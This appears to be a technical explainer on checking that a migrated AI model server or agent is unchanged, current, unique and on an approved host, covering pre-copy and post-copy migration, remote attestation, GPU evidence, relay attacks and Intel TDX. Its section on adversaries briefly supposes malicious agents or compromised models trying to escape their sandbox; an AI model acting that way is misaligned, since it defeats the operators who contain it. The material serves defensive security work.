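# Verifying that a running AI workload is unchanged and in the right place after live migration

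## What live migration moves and what has to be verified

Live migration moves a running program from one physical machine, the source, to another, the destination, with only a brief pause in its execution. The program usually moves inside a virtual machine, a complete computer in software with its own operating system. The virtual machine runs under a hypervisor, the host software that creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them. The program continues without restarting and keeps its memory contents, open network connections and address. Ordinarily, neither the program nor anyone communicating with it detects the move.

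Operators want that invisibility, but it also makes a migration hard to check from outside. Suppose a hospital rents a server to run a language model, and the hospital's auditor has approved one model on one type of machine in one country. After a migration, the server answers at the same address and in the same way as before. It would also do this if the operator had resumed an hour-old copy, moved the server across a border, or left the original running alongside the new one.

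Forbidding migration would also have drawbacks. Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* lists the usual reasons for a move: work on hardware, networks and power, security patches to the host, and components that show signs of failing. *Live Migration of Virtual Machines* (Clark, Fraser and colleagues, 2005), an early and detailed account of the technique, also describes administrators rearranging machines across a cluster to relieve congested hosts. If a customer insists that a workload never move, the operator must either interrupt it or leave its host unpatched.

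Routine live migration still mostly excludes large AI models. At Google Cloud, virtual machines (VMs) with graphics processors (GPUs) have to stop for host maintenance and can then restart. Google gives 60 minutes' notice before the stop for most GPU types and 10 minutes for several newer ones. It also doesn't support live migration for its own AI chips, the Cloud TPUs, or for most of its confidential VMs, whose memory the processor encrypts against the host. An agent whose own program runs on ordinary processors and calls a model elsewhere is much easier to move.

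### Pre-copy and post-copy

The simplest way to move a machine is to stop it, copy everything to the new host and start it again there. The time when the workload runs on neither host is called the blackout, and with this method it grows in proportion to memory. For example, a server might hold 160 GB of state, with 140 GB for a model that has 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, and 20 GB for the operating system, the serving program and its working data. Copying this over a link that carries 12.5 GB (100 gigabits) per second takes 12.8 seconds, during which users get no answer.

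Pre-copy shortens the blackout by copying memory while the program still runs. The hypervisor sends all of memory once and tracks which pages (small fixed-size blocks) the program changes during the transfer. It then resends those pages, then the pages that changed during that round, and so on until so little is left that it can pause the program and send the remainder. Clark and colleagues used this method to move a web server under a benchmark load with 210 milliseconds of downtime, and a *Quake 3* game server with 60 milliseconds.

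Wang, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Virtual Machine Migration Planning in Software-Defined Networks*, set out the arithmetic. Call the memory V, the bandwidth B and the rate at which the program changes memory D. The opening round, round 0, sends V and takes V/B seconds. In that time the program changes D × V/B of memory, which round 1 has to send. Each round is smaller than the one before by the same factor, so round i sends

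$$V_i = V\left(\frac{D}{B}\right)^i$$

If the server in the example changes 1.25 GB of memory per second, the factor is one tenth:

| Round | Data sent | Time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 GB | 12.8 s | running on the source |
| 1 | 16 GB | 1.28 s | running on the source |
| 2 | 1.6 GB | 0.128 s | running on the source |
| Final copy | 0.16 GB | about 0.013 s | paused |

The whole transfer takes about 14.2 seconds, close to the approximation V/(B − D) that Wang and colleagues derive for cases where the last remainder is small. The blackout drops from 12.8 seconds to about 13 milliseconds, plus the time the destination needs to resume the machine.

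The result depends heavily on D. When D is 10 GB per second, the factor is 0.8, and the hypervisor needs 31 rounds and about 64 seconds to reduce the remainder to 0.16 GB. If the program changes memory faster than the link can carry it, the remainder never shrinks, and Clark and colleagues conclude that the hypervisor should then immediately stop the virtual machine and copy the rest.

The formula also assumes that changes accumulate steadily, but real programs write to some pages repeatedly and leave most of the others alone. Clark and colleagues call the busy pages the writable working set and leave them for the final copy, because sending them earlier is wasted effort. In a model server, the weights do not change while it answers questions, so all the writing falls within the other 20 GB. A more serious problem is that the calculation treats all 160 GB as ordinary memory, which the hypervisor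 can track page by page. A GPU keeps the weights in its own memory, which this tracking does not cover. The 13 milliseconds is an idealised figure for the network's part of the migration.

Operators have several remedies when pre-copy does not converge. The hypervisor can pause the guest (the virtual machine) and finish the copy. *Analysis of techniques for ensuring migration completion with KVM* (2016), a study of the hypervisor built into Linux, gives a worst-case pause of about 6 seconds for a guest with 8 GB of memory on a 10-gigabit link. The hypervisor can also slow the guest down so that it changes less memory. QEMU, the program that usually runs virtual machines on KVM, begins by taking away 20% of the guest's processor time, which users of a model server would notice as slower answers.

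In post-copy, the source sends the processor state before the memory, so the program can resume on the destination almost at once, according to *Post-copy live migration of virtual machines*. When the program touches a page that has not arrived, it waits while the destination fetches that page from the source. According to QEMU's *Postcopy*, the source also sends the remaining pages without waiting for requests, and when the destination requests a page, the source moves on to the pages near it. Each page crosses the network at most once after the switch, so the traffic has an upper limit however fast the program writes. In the example, that limit is 160 GB, compared with nearly 178 GB for pre-copy.

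During post-copy, the workload depends on two machines and the link between them for the 12.8 seconds or more that the pages take to arrive. If either machine fails, the guest is lost, according to QEMU's documentation. If the network fails, both sides pause, and an administrator can reconnect them and continue. Pre-copy is safer in this respect because the source holds a complete, usable copy until the end. Many systems combine the two methods. QEMU can start with pre-copy and switch to post-copy if it takes too long, and Intel's scheme for encrypted virtual machines has a pre-copy phase before the blackout and a post-copy phase after it.

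Pre-copy and post-copy differ in when the migrated state can be verified. With pre-copy, the destination holds the entire state before running any of it, so a verifier could in principle check the whole image during the blackout. With post-copy, the program starts running before all of its state has arrived, so the destination has to check each page as it arrives.

### The state of an AI workload

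Memory is the largest part of what moves. Oracle's *First principles eliminating VM downtime with OCIs live migration*, an operator's account of its own service, separates persistent state from runtime state. Persistent state includes disks, settings that survive a power cut, and the machine's configuration and device layout. Runtime state includes memory, the state of connected devices and the state that the virtual network keeps about the machine. If a virtual machine uses a physical device directly, that device also holds runtime state.

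For a model server, this inventory also includes the weights, the program that runs them, and the configuration, which sets limits such as the maximum length of a conversation. The server also holds the KV cache, which stores intermediate attention values for the text a language model has processed so far, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. The state of the random-number generator matters because a model usually picks each next word by a weighted random draw, and a restarted generator will produce different draws. A training run also has optimiser state, typically running averages over past updates, which determine how the next update changes the weights.

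Migrating an AI agent involves still more state. *MVVM* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for moving agents between phones, servers and clouds, and lists conversation history, partly finished reasoning and live connections to outside tools among the state that has to move with the KV cache. The list should also include the agent's prompts, longer-term memory, credentials and pending actions. For example, an agent may have sent a payment order just before the blackout and still be waiting for the receipt, which neither the weights nor the code would show.

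Different parts of the state need different tests, so it helps to sort them by what should be true of each after the migration. Comparing the whole state before and after would fail even for a perfect migration, because some of it changes with every word the model produces and some has to change when the host does.

| After the move, this state must | Examples | Check |
|---|---|---|
| be identical | weights of a model in service, code, configuration, fixed prompts | compare hashes |
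| descend from the source's last state | KV cache, random-number state, optimiser state, conversation and agent memory, pending actions | authenticate it and establish its order |
| be different | device identities, keys bound to the old host | obtain new ones and check that they belong to the approved destination |

A hash is a short value computed from data of any length so that, in practice, nobody can find different data with the same value. The common SHA-256 function reduces 140 GB of weights to 32 bytes. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a customer who knows the correct hash can detect the change without holding a copy of the model.

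Changing state can't be checked against a value known in advance. The destination has to establish that the data came from the genuine source and that no newer version exists. The second requirement is easy to overlook. In pre-copy, a page that the program keeps changing is sent several times, and every version is authentic. If a host on the way delivered an early version and dropped the later ones, each page would carry a valid proof of origin, but the server would resume with a mixture of old and new memory that never existed on the source. For this reason, the encrypted virtual machines that Intel's processors support must import successive copies of the same memory in order, oldest first, as *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) explains. Resuming a whole workload from a genuine but outdated copy is a rollback. *Reinforcing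 Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) treats rollback, replay and unauthorised cloning as dangers that any migration of protected applications has to address.

Some state should not be the same after migration. Protected applications often seal stored data, encrypting it under a key that the processor derives for that machine and that program. Vasileaidis and colleagues stress that such state is tightly bound to the hardware. The application has to unseal the data on the source, send it over a protected channel and seal it again on the destination. Device identity should also change, so a destination that presented the source's identity would be cause for alarm.

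Some items don't fit in a single row. During training, the weights change at every step, so they belong with the state that must follow from the source's last state, and a hash of earlier weights is of little use. An agent's credentials are harder to place because a copied password or access token works at the destination but also works for anyone who still holds the old copy. Issuing a new credential to the destination and cancelling the old one is safer where the outside service allows it.

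### How remote attestation works

Someone who controls the machine can easily compare a hash, but a remote customer has to rely on the machine to report it, and whoever controls the machine can make it report the value the customer expects. Remote attestation addresses this by having a protected component sign the report. One such component is the TPM, a chip that stores measurements and signs reports of them. A measurement is a hash of code or configuration, recorded when the machine loads it.

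A TPM keeps measurements in registers that software cannot simply overwrite. According to the project documentation of tpm2-software (2020), which maintains open-source TPM tools, the only way to change such a register is to extend it: the chip joins the new value to the old one, hashes the pair, and stores the result. In symbols,

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

where m is the new measurement and H the hash function. The final value therefore depends on everything that went in and on the order in which it did. Malicious software that loads late can add entries but cannot remove the record of its own loading. Apart from one register for debugging, the registers return to their starting values only when the TPM resets.

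The other common component is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that shields code and data from the host's software. A confidential virtual machine (VM) runs entirely inside a TEE. The processor measures the VM as the host builds it, and the VM can later obtain a signed report.

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the internet's main standards body, give the parties names that most of the field now uses. The attester is the machine under examination. The verifier judges its evidence, and the relying party acts on the judgement. Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures*, a draft from the same body, set out the exchange between them. For the 160 GB server it would run like this:

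1. The verifier sends the destination a challenge containing a fresh random number, a nonce, that nobody could have guessed.
2. The destination collects its measurements, and its TPM or TEE signs them together with the nonce, using a key that only this component holds. It may add a log of the events behind the measurements.
3. The verifier appraises the evidence. It checks that the signature leads back to a manufacturer it accepts and that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the expected values under its policy.
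4. The relying party receives the result and decides what to do, for instance whether to release the key that decrypts the model's weights.

Without the nonce, a machine could record a good report on Monday, load altered software on Tuesday and send Monday's report to anyone who asked. In the last step, a person or an organisation decides whether to trust the machine. The RATS architecture distinguishes this decision from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the machine itself.

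The exchange has gaps that matter for migration. A TPM relies on other software to supply its measurements, as the architecture document by Birkholz and colleagues points out, so the evidence is only as good as that software. This is one reason to keep the trusted computing base small, meaning the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Measurements also describe what a machine loaded, but a migrated workload arrives in mid-run, with memory that no boot-time record describes. The 2026 draft by Birkholz and colleagues separates boot-time from runtime integrity and bases its examples on boot-time integrity, which is what established practice covers. The nonce shows that the destination signed the report recently, but not that the workload's state is current. A server that has just resumed from last week's memory can still sign a fresh nonce.

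### Possible adversaries

How much protection a check gives depends on who is trying to defeat it. In an ordinary migration, the customer has no defence against the operator of the host. The hypervisor can read and alter all of the guest's memory. Swidowski and colleagues note that the two hosts also authenticate each other and set up the secure channel themselves, so the customer has to trust the operator that this was done properly. Confidential VMs are designed to remove the hypervisor, the host's operating system and its firmware from the trusted computing base, so that confidentiality and integrity hold even if an attacker controls them. They do not guarantee availability, because whoever runs the host can always withhold processor time or memory from the guest.

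An attacker on the network can read the traffic between source and destination, change it, replay it, block it, or pose as the destination. Encryption and mutual authentication prevent most of these attacks, which are the best-understood part of the problem. They do not help if the legitimate endpoint is hostile.

Physical access is harder to judge. Yang and colleagues allow their attacker to read the leftover contents of unprotected memory chips, tap unencrypted connections on the circuit board and observe power use and timing, but assume the attacker cannot break the encryption that protects a TEE's memory. They do not test this assumption, and the security of every confidential VM depends on a similar one. It deserves the most suspicion when the operator is the adversary, because the operator has physical access to the hardware.

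Finally, the workload itself may be hostile. Yang and colleagues consider malicious agents and compromised models that try to break out of their sandbox or reach parts of the system closed to them. Migration gives such a workload a new host to attack. Checking that the workload is unchanged cannot reveal that an attacker had already taken over an agent on the source, because a flawless migration delivers the compromised agent intact and every comparison of hashes and sequence numbers succeeds.

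An operator, customer or auditor checking a migration needs to establish whether the workload's code, weights and configuration are unchanged, whether its state is the latest or a genuine copy from an earlier time, and whether it is the only copy. They also need to know which physical machine and territory the workload is in, and what it is doing there. Clark and colleagues had to deal with duplicate copies in 2005, since both hosts hold a complete suspended machine at the end of the blackout. Their protocol keeps the source's copy primary until the destination has confirmed receipt and the source has acknowledged it, which works as long as both hosts follow the protocol.

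## Checking the destination host and releasing secrets to it

Operators have to check the destination before sending it any secrets, because nobody can recall a disk key or a page of memory once another machine holds a readable copy. An operator who finds altered firmware before the transfer can keep the workload running on the source and pick another host. If the operator finds it afterward, the only option is to replace the keys and treat the data as exposed.

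A VM that moves with its memory carries its keys in that memory, so the source has to approve the destination before it sends the first memory page. For Intel's encrypted VMs, a dedicated service makes this decision by following a migration policy. An operator can also prepare a new confidential VM on the destination and move only the application's state into it. The new VM then has to request the disk and model keys. The checks are largely the same either way, but they are easier to follow with a new VM, which has to pass them one at a time to get its keys.

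### Measured boot and enrolment

A server's firmware starts a bootloader, which starts the operating system's kernel, which loads drivers and the hypervisor. Secure boot blocks any of these stages that lacks an accepted signature. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), NVIDIA's own white paper, describes how this works on a GPU server. The firmware checks the bootloader's signature against certificates stored on the motherboard, and the machine halts if the signature is missing or belongs to a revoked certificate.

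Measured boot records what software a host loads but doesn't block any of it. Each stage hashes the next one and extends a TPM register with the result before handing over control, so a remote verifier can later check what ran. Secure boot alone is not enough, because vendors sign every release, including those later found to be vulnerable. An attacker who controls the host can reinstall an old release, and secure boot will accept it unless someone has revoked it. Measured boot records the old release's hash, which lets the verifier detect it.

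Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend that the host attest all its hardware before it launches the hypervisor. The confidential VM then repeats most of the boot checks itself, including the signature checks on its drivers, because it cannot rely on the host's report.

A TPM's signature is useful only if the verifier knows which machine the TPM belongs to. The operator establishes this by enrolling the server when installing it. The TPM comes with an endorsement key and a certificate from its manufacturer, and the operator records both against the server's serial number and hardware type. The TPM also creates a separate attestation key for signing reports. To confirm that both keys are in the same chip, the enrolment service encrypts a random secret so that only a TPM holding both keys can recover it. The verifier can then treat reports signed with that attestation key as coming from that server.

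Enrolment is easy to skip because hardware attestation works without it. A manufacturer's certificate shows that a processor is genuine, but anyone can buy a genuine processor. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes acceptance through the hardware vendor's certificates from authorisation by the service or cloud provider, and concludes that hardware attestation alone does not establish that a service is authorised. If the hospital's auditor checks only that the hardware is genuine, a suitable server owned and housed by a stranger will pass.

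### Evidence from the processor and the GPU

The processor signs a report on the confidential VM, but the report may cover less than a customer expects. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) divides attestation into four levels: the hardware, the platform firmware, the guest's kernel, and all the remaining software. The most basic deployed attestation covers mainly the hardware and firmware, and only as they were at launch. A model server is part of the remaining software, so a destination could pass this check while running any serving program. The paper adds that cloud providers do not always expose evidence for the whole stack.

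A vTPM, a software TPM inside the VM, can extend the record to the kernel and the programs above it. The VM then has to protect the vTPM from the software that the vTPM measures. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a research system that runs many AI agents inside one confidential VM. Omega protects the vTPM by keeping it in a small monitor at the highest privilege level that AMD's processors provide within a VM. The processor measures the monitor at launch, and the vTPM measures everything that loads afterwards.

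None of this covers the GPU, which has its own memory and firmware. NVIDIA's H100 and its successors have a confidential mode and can sign reports about themselves. NVIDIA has published few details, so Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced the process together from patents, driver code and experiments on the H100:

1. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each chip during manufacture. When the GPU starts, unchangeable boot code authenticates the next piece of firmware and measures it together with the chip's security fuses. The GPU derives an attestation key from these measurements, and the identity key signs a certificate for it.
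2. The verifier runs inside the confidential VM and obtains a chain of five certificates leading from the GPU to NVIDIA's root. Some of them come from the driver, so the verifier substitutes its own copy of the root certificate in case the driver is compromised. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain.
3. The verifier requests a signed report, which contains 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's boot firmware.
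4. It downloads NVIDIA's reference integrity manifests for those versions. These are signed lists of the permitted measurements, and a single record that does not match is enough to fail the GPU.
5. If every check succeeds, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, programs can run on the GPU only after attestation has succeeded.

Gu, Stephen and colleagues point out that secure boot alone is not enough on the GPU either, and that someone with access to the host can freely change the GPU's confidential-computing settings. Attestation covers both the firmware version and these settings.

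The procedure depends heavily on NVIDIA, which makes the GPU, certifies its key, publishes the expected measurements and runs the revocation service. A customer can verify that NVIDIA approved the firmware but cannot independently check what the firmware does. Gu, Stephen and colleagues could not determine which of two internal processors produces the report, because NVIDIA's patents are inconsistent with one of its presentations. They also found that 1,042 of about 4.2 million register locations still returned non-zero values to the host in confidential mode, and called on NVIDIA to explain what these registers do.

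Checking the CPU and GPU reports separately doesn't show that the GPU in the report is the one attached to the VM. A dishonest host with one GPU in confidential mode and another in ordinary mode could attach the ordinary one to the hospital's VM and answer the GPU challenge with a report from the confidential one. Both reports would be genuine, but the weights would end up in memory that the host can read unless the software in the VM refuses to use an unprotected GPU.

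Omega closes this gap by joining the evidence. Its software in the VM attests the GPU and then opens an encrypted session with it. When it requests the CPU report, it supplies three values for the processor to sign:

$$\text{user data} = \big(n,\; H(\text{GPU report}),\; H(K)\big)$$

Here n is the user's nonce and K is a public key whose private half stays inside the VM. The GPU hash alone would show only that the VM's software had received that report. The verifier also needs the measurement of that software to confirm that the software opens sessions only with a GPU it has checked.

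### Appraisal and release of the keys

In the RATS architecture of Birkholz and colleagues, the processor and the GPU together are the attester. Their manufacturers are endorsers, which vouch for the keys that sign the evidence. The reference value providers are NVIDIA, which supplies the expected measurements for the GPU's firmware, and the customer or its software supplier, which supplies those for the VM's image. The relying party is the key service, which holds the disk and model keys and decides whether to release them.

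Red Hat described a working version of this arrangement in May 2026. An agent in the new VM authenticates itself to the key service, receives a challenge, and replies with both the CPU and GPU evidence. The attestation service checks the CPU evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service. It then issues a token with grades for each device in eight areas, including hardware, configuration and executables. Grades from 2 to 31 are affirming. The agent sends the token with its key request, and by default the key service releases the key only if the results for both devices are affirming.

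In Red Hat's example token, the CPU scores 2 for hardware, 2 for configuration and 4 for executables, and its overall status is affirming. But instance identity scores 0 for both the CPU and the GPU, which means that the verifier made no claim about it. A key service could therefore use this token to confirm that a machine is of an acceptable kind, but not to identify the machine. An operator who wants to admit only enrolled hosts has to add that rule.

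Red Hat's setup also allows only one confidential GPU per container, and the two GPUs it tested, the H100 and the RTX PRO 6000, each have less than 100 GB of memory, so the 140 GB model would not fit. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode for H100-generation servers that gives all eight GPUs to one confidential VM but leaves the traffic between GPUs unencrypted. The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt that traffic too. A verifier would need a report from every GPU, and the customer's policy would have to state whether unencrypted links are acceptable.

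The policy can require one exact hash for a VM image, but this is impractical for firmware, because vendors update it often and many versions are acceptable. The evidence therefore also includes a security version number (SVN) for each component of the trusted computing base, indicating which security fixes the component has. The policy sets a minimum SVN, or floor, for each component. The verifier must check each SVN against its own floor, because an average would let new microcode make up for outdated firmware.

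Suppose the hospital's operator proposes a new host for the model server. The values below are invented, and for brevity the table treats the eight GPUs as one:

| Field | Expected | Reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | the number just sent | the same number | pass |
| Host identity | on the enrolment list | listed | pass |
| Debugging of the VM | off | off | pass |
| CPU firmware SVN | 8 or higher | 7 | **fail** |
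| VM image | hash of the approved image | the same hash | pass |
| GPU certificates | valid and unrevoked | valid and unrevoked | pass |
| GPU firmware | listed in NVIDIA's manifest | listed | pass |
| GPU confidential mode | on | on | pass |
| GPU report's hash in CPU report | hash of the attached GPU report | the same hash | pass |
| Public key's hash in CPU report | hash of the key presented | the same hash | pass |

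The key service refuses both keys, and the workload stays on the source. Nothing here suggests an attack, and somebody probably missed an update. But if the vulnerability fixed in version 8 lets the host tamper with a VM, the host may also be able to falsify other measurements, so the nine passed checks can't make up for the failed one. The operator has to update the firmware, restart the host and submit new evidence in response to a new nonce. Lowering the minimum version to 7 would also let the migration go ahead, which is a good reason to require separate approval for policy changes. The table has no row for the country because this evidence doesn't establish it.

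Once a host passes, the key service can release the keys in stages. It releases the disk key first so that the VM can load its software. The VM then reports the measurements of that software and receives the model key if they match. Red Hat's agent can similarly fetch the keys for checking and decrypting a program's image early on, and the key pair for the program's network identity later. The key service should encrypt each secret to the public key in the evidence so that only the attested VM can read it.

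### Checking 140 GB of weights

The model's owner signs a manifest so that the decrypted files can be checked against the approved model, since a decryption key alone does not show that they match. The manifest lists the files with their sizes and hashes, and includes a version number to distinguish it from older manifests, whose signatures are still valid. The list has to include the configuration and any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without changing the main file. It cannot cover prompts and tools that an agent picks up while running.

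A single hash over 140 GB gives no answer until the computer has read the last byte. A hash tree allows piecemeal checking. The owner splits the weights into 35,000 blocks of 4 MB, hashes each block, and then hashes the results in pairs:

$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}} \,\|\, h_{\text{right}})$$

After 16 levels one value remains, the root, which is all the manifest needs for the weights. To check a block, the destination hashes it and combines the result with one neighbouring hash at each level until it reaches the root. With SHA-256 that takes 16 hashes of 32 bytes, or 512 bytes of proof per block. The destination can check blocks as they arrive, in any order, which suits post-copy migration. If a block is damaged, the destination can fetch 4 MB again instead of 140 GB.

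In their tests of Omega, Bodea and colleagues needed 15.6 seconds to attest a model with SHA-384. They do not give that model's size, but their performance tests used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 at 8 bits per parameter, or about 8 GB. If they attested the same model, the rate was about 0.5 GB per second, and attesting 140 GB would take about four and a half minutes. The network in the running example transfers 140 GB in about 11 seconds.

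Hashing would therefore be a bottleneck on a single processor core. With a hash tree, many cores can hash different blocks at once, and about 25 cores would keep up with the network at that rate. An operator can also store a copy of the weights on the new host and check it before the migration begins, so that none of this hashing happens during the blackout.

The VM then has to copy the checked weights to the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the driver and GPU encrypt this traffic and attach an authentication tag to each message, so the receiver can detect any change in transit. Once on the GPU, the weights depend on its confidential mode for protection, and the earlier hash check does not detect changes made there.

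Repeating every measurement for every request would be far too slow, so Omega uses what Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation, which measures only what is new. The user attests the platform once. When a user first invokes an application, Omega measures its code, model, adapters and policy and keeps the results in protected memory. For each request, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the output, and returns a report that combines these new measurements with the stored ones and the user's nonce.

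| Component | Time to attest | When Omega has to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 s | new platform |
| Model | 15.6 s | new model |
| Agent | 1.6 s | new agent |
| Input and output | about 0.2 s | every request |

Attestation takes about 25.7 seconds for the first request and about 0.2 seconds for later ones. Bodea and colleagues verified the protocol with an automated prover, assuming that the underlying CPU and GPU attestation works correctly. Their prototype is less complete than the design, and they evaluated it without trusted boot or the separation of privilege levels that protects the vTPM. Their end-to-end speed comparison also leaves out measurement time.

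Migration would invalidate the platform result that Omega stores, because it describes the old host. The destination would have to repeat the platform check, which takes about 8 seconds if its hardware is similar, but it can do this while the workload is still running on the source. The stored measurement of the model would remain usable only if the transfer delivered the protected memory intact.

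### Evidence from the wrong machine

A nonce proves that evidence is fresh, but not that it comes from the machine presenting it. A rogue host can ask the key service for the model key, forward the service's nonce to a genuine, fully patched server, and present that server's evidence as its own. Every signature and measurement will be correct, so the rogue host will get the key if the service sends it over the existing connection. The service can prevent this by encrypting the model key to the public key named in the evidence, so that only the genuine server can decrypt it.

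The model server's users face a similar danger, which Gu, Chen and colleagues call an endpoint-substitution relay. An attacker reads the user's request at a false endpoint, passes it to the genuine service and returns its answer. The hospital's staff would get correct replies while somebody else read the patient data. Ordinary TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, doesn't prevent this if the attacker has stolen the private key for the server's certificate.

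Tying the evidence to a key in the connection helps, but the protection depends on how long that key stays in use. Gu, Chen and colleagues compare over a dozen designs, including these:

| Design | Key that the evidence covers | How long the binding can be reused |
|---|---|---|
| Attested TLS with a key from a certificate authority | the server's certificate key | long-lived |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | a key that decrypts users' requests | until the next periodic renewal |
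| TLSLatch | the server's key share for one connection | that connection only |

With a long-lived binding to the certificate key, a thief who obtains that one key can pose as the service and also present evidence that appears to vouch for the connection. TLSLatch, which Gu, Chen and colleagues designed, avoids this by using a value that TLS 1.3 already creates afresh. In a full handshake, the server picks a secret number y and sends the client the public key share Y = g^y, from which the two sides derive the keys for their connection. A program in the confidential VM watches for Y leaving a local connection and requests evidence that contains

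$$b = H(\text{server role},\; \text{group},\; Y)$$

where the group identifies the mathematical setting of the exchange. The client computes the same hash from the Y that it received. An attacker who substitutes another key share has no matching evidence for it, and one who forwards the genuine Y cannot derive the connection's keys without y.

On the client's side, a gate lets the opening TLS message through and holds back all later outgoing data until the evidence passes verification. The gate then stops intervening, and the application continues over ordinary TLS. This requires no changes to the application, the TLS library or the certificates.

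Gu, Chen and colleagues tested TLSLatch on a server with a Hygon processor, a Chinese design with its own form of confidential VM. Sending 1 KB over a new connection took 6.09 milliseconds from a Linux client, 13.04 from Windows and 10.53 from macOS, 2.89 to 5.84 milliseconds more than plain TLS. For 64 MB, the overhead was between 0.4% and 4.6%, because the gate no longer processes the data after it opens.

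The overhead is much higher for a server that accepts many short connections. The processor takes about 3.4 milliseconds to produce each report, and with 64 concurrent requests TLSLatch handled about 271 per second. Plain TLS handled roughly 3,075, an estimate based on the figures for a batch mode that reached 94.1% of its throughput. The batch mode covers many connections with one report, but it confirms the endpoint only after sending the data, which is too late for patient records. The oldest connection in a batch waited between 4.4 and 4.7 seconds for that confirmation.

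The security argument for TLSLatch assumes that the VM's kernel and TLS library keep y secret. It does not cover an attacker who has the service's credentials and controls a confidential VM that the client's policy accepts. Enrolment defends against this attacker if the client's policy checks enrolment.

Once TLSLatch approves a connection, the approval lasts until the connection closes, even if the two sides refresh their encryption keys. When live migration moves a VM with its memory, its open connections move too, but the client's approval still refers to the old host. The operator should close these connections after the switch so that clients have to check the destination. Users may notice a brief interruption, which is acceptable because the check lets them know where their data is going.

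### Expiry and reissue

An attestation result describes a host at one moment. Red Hat's token includes its time of issue, and the relying party has to decide how old a token it will accept. Some events should cancel a result whatever its age: a restart, a firmware change, a revoked certificate, a higher SVN floor after somebody discovers a vulnerability, or a GPU reset. Evidence tied to a GPU session is worthless after a reset because that session has ended. NVIDIA (2025), in its operations guide for confidential GPUs, explains that the session keys shared with the GPU disappear when the driver shuts the device down, and that the GPU must reset and wipe itself before it can open another session.

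A host could restart its GPU or alter its settings while the source is still copying memory. The operator should therefore complete the full appraisal before copying starts, then request a fresh CPU report just before the switch. Such a report took 3.4 milliseconds on Gu, Chen and colleagues' hardware, which is short even compared with the idealised 13-millisecond blackout.

Expiry only stops the key service from releasing more secrets. A host that already has the model key keeps it, so the owner would have to re-encrypt the weights under a new key to prevent that host from decrypting future copies.

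Credentials that belong to the workload need replacing after every move. A certificate issued on the strength of the source's evidence makes a claim about a machine that the workload has left. The source may also still hold the private key, in leftover memory or in a backup. The replacement follows the same steps as the original issue:

1. The destination creates a new key pair inside its TEE and includes the public key's hash in fresh evidence.
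2. The issuer appraises the evidence, checks the host against the enrolment list and signs a certificate with a short lifetime.
3. The workload switches to the new certificate, and the issuer revokes the old one along with any access tokens that the source held.

Revoking the old certificate before the new one works interrupts the service, while waiting leaves a period in which both are valid. Short certificate lifetimes limit that period even for clients that rarely check for revocation. Some outside services issue one permanent access key and offer no way to replace it automatically, so the customer has to rely on the operator to erase the key from the source host.

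## Moving an encrypted virtual machine on Intel TDX

In an ordinary migration, the hypervisor reads the VM's memory on the source host and writes it to the destination host. Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technology for confidential VMs, prevents this. The processor encrypts a VM's private memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot access. Each host generates its own key, so the destination could not decrypt encrypted memory copied from the source.

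Two other components do the work that requires access to the VM's contents. The TDX module, Intel's software on each host, exports the VM's state on the source and imports it on the destination. It runs in a protected processor mode, in memory that the hypervisor cannot reach. The migration TD (trust domain, Intel's name for a confidential VM) is a small helper VM on each host that checks whether the other host is acceptable and passes on the keys for the transfer. AMD's migration agent has a similar role.

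The hypervisor still allocates memory, starts each step and carries the encrypted data between the hosts. The migrating VM takes no part in the migration and, according to Intel's (2025) architecture specification for the feature, does not directly detect it.

### Agreeing on the helper, the host and the keys

When the hypervisor builds a VM that may need to migrate, it marks the VM as migratable and binds a migration TD to it. The TDX module hashes the migration TD's identity record, which includes the measurement of its code, and stores the hash with the VM. Whenever a migration TD later tries to handle the VM's keys, the module recomputes that TD's hash and compares it with the stored one.

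The host has to bind the helper, called a migration TD, before the module finalises the VM's measurement, so that the binding appears in the VM's attestation reports. If the host could bind a helper later, the hospital might approve a VM that had none and release the model key. The host could then bind its own helper and use it to extract the session keys. The host doesn't have to keep the helper running until migration. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel on Intel TDX1.5* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes pre-binding, in which the host declares the helper's hash in advance and starts the matching helper when it needs one.

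To prepare a migration, the destination's hypervisor creates an empty VM with a new memory key and binds a migration TD to that VM as well. The two migration TDs attest to each other so that an impostor cannot receive the VM. They also agree on a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets them derive the same secret from messages that anyone may read. The hypervisors relay these messages but cannot derive the secret. Any vendor may write a migration TD, and Intel leaves the details of this exchange to the vendor, so a customer who approves a migration TD also approves how it authenticates the other side.

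Each migration TD then checks the other host against a migration policy. Swidowski and colleagues say the policy includes the VM's permitted attributes, the allowed SVNs and the protocol version. Intel also lists platform features and requirements for the other migration TD. The policy guards against a destination that is genuine but vulnerable. In the hospital's example, the proposed host's CPU firmware had an SVN of 7 and the minimum was 8, so the source's migration TD would refuse the migration before the TDX module exported any memory. The policy doesn't check the hypervisor, because TDX treats every hypervisor as potentially hostile. None of the listed inputs is a location.

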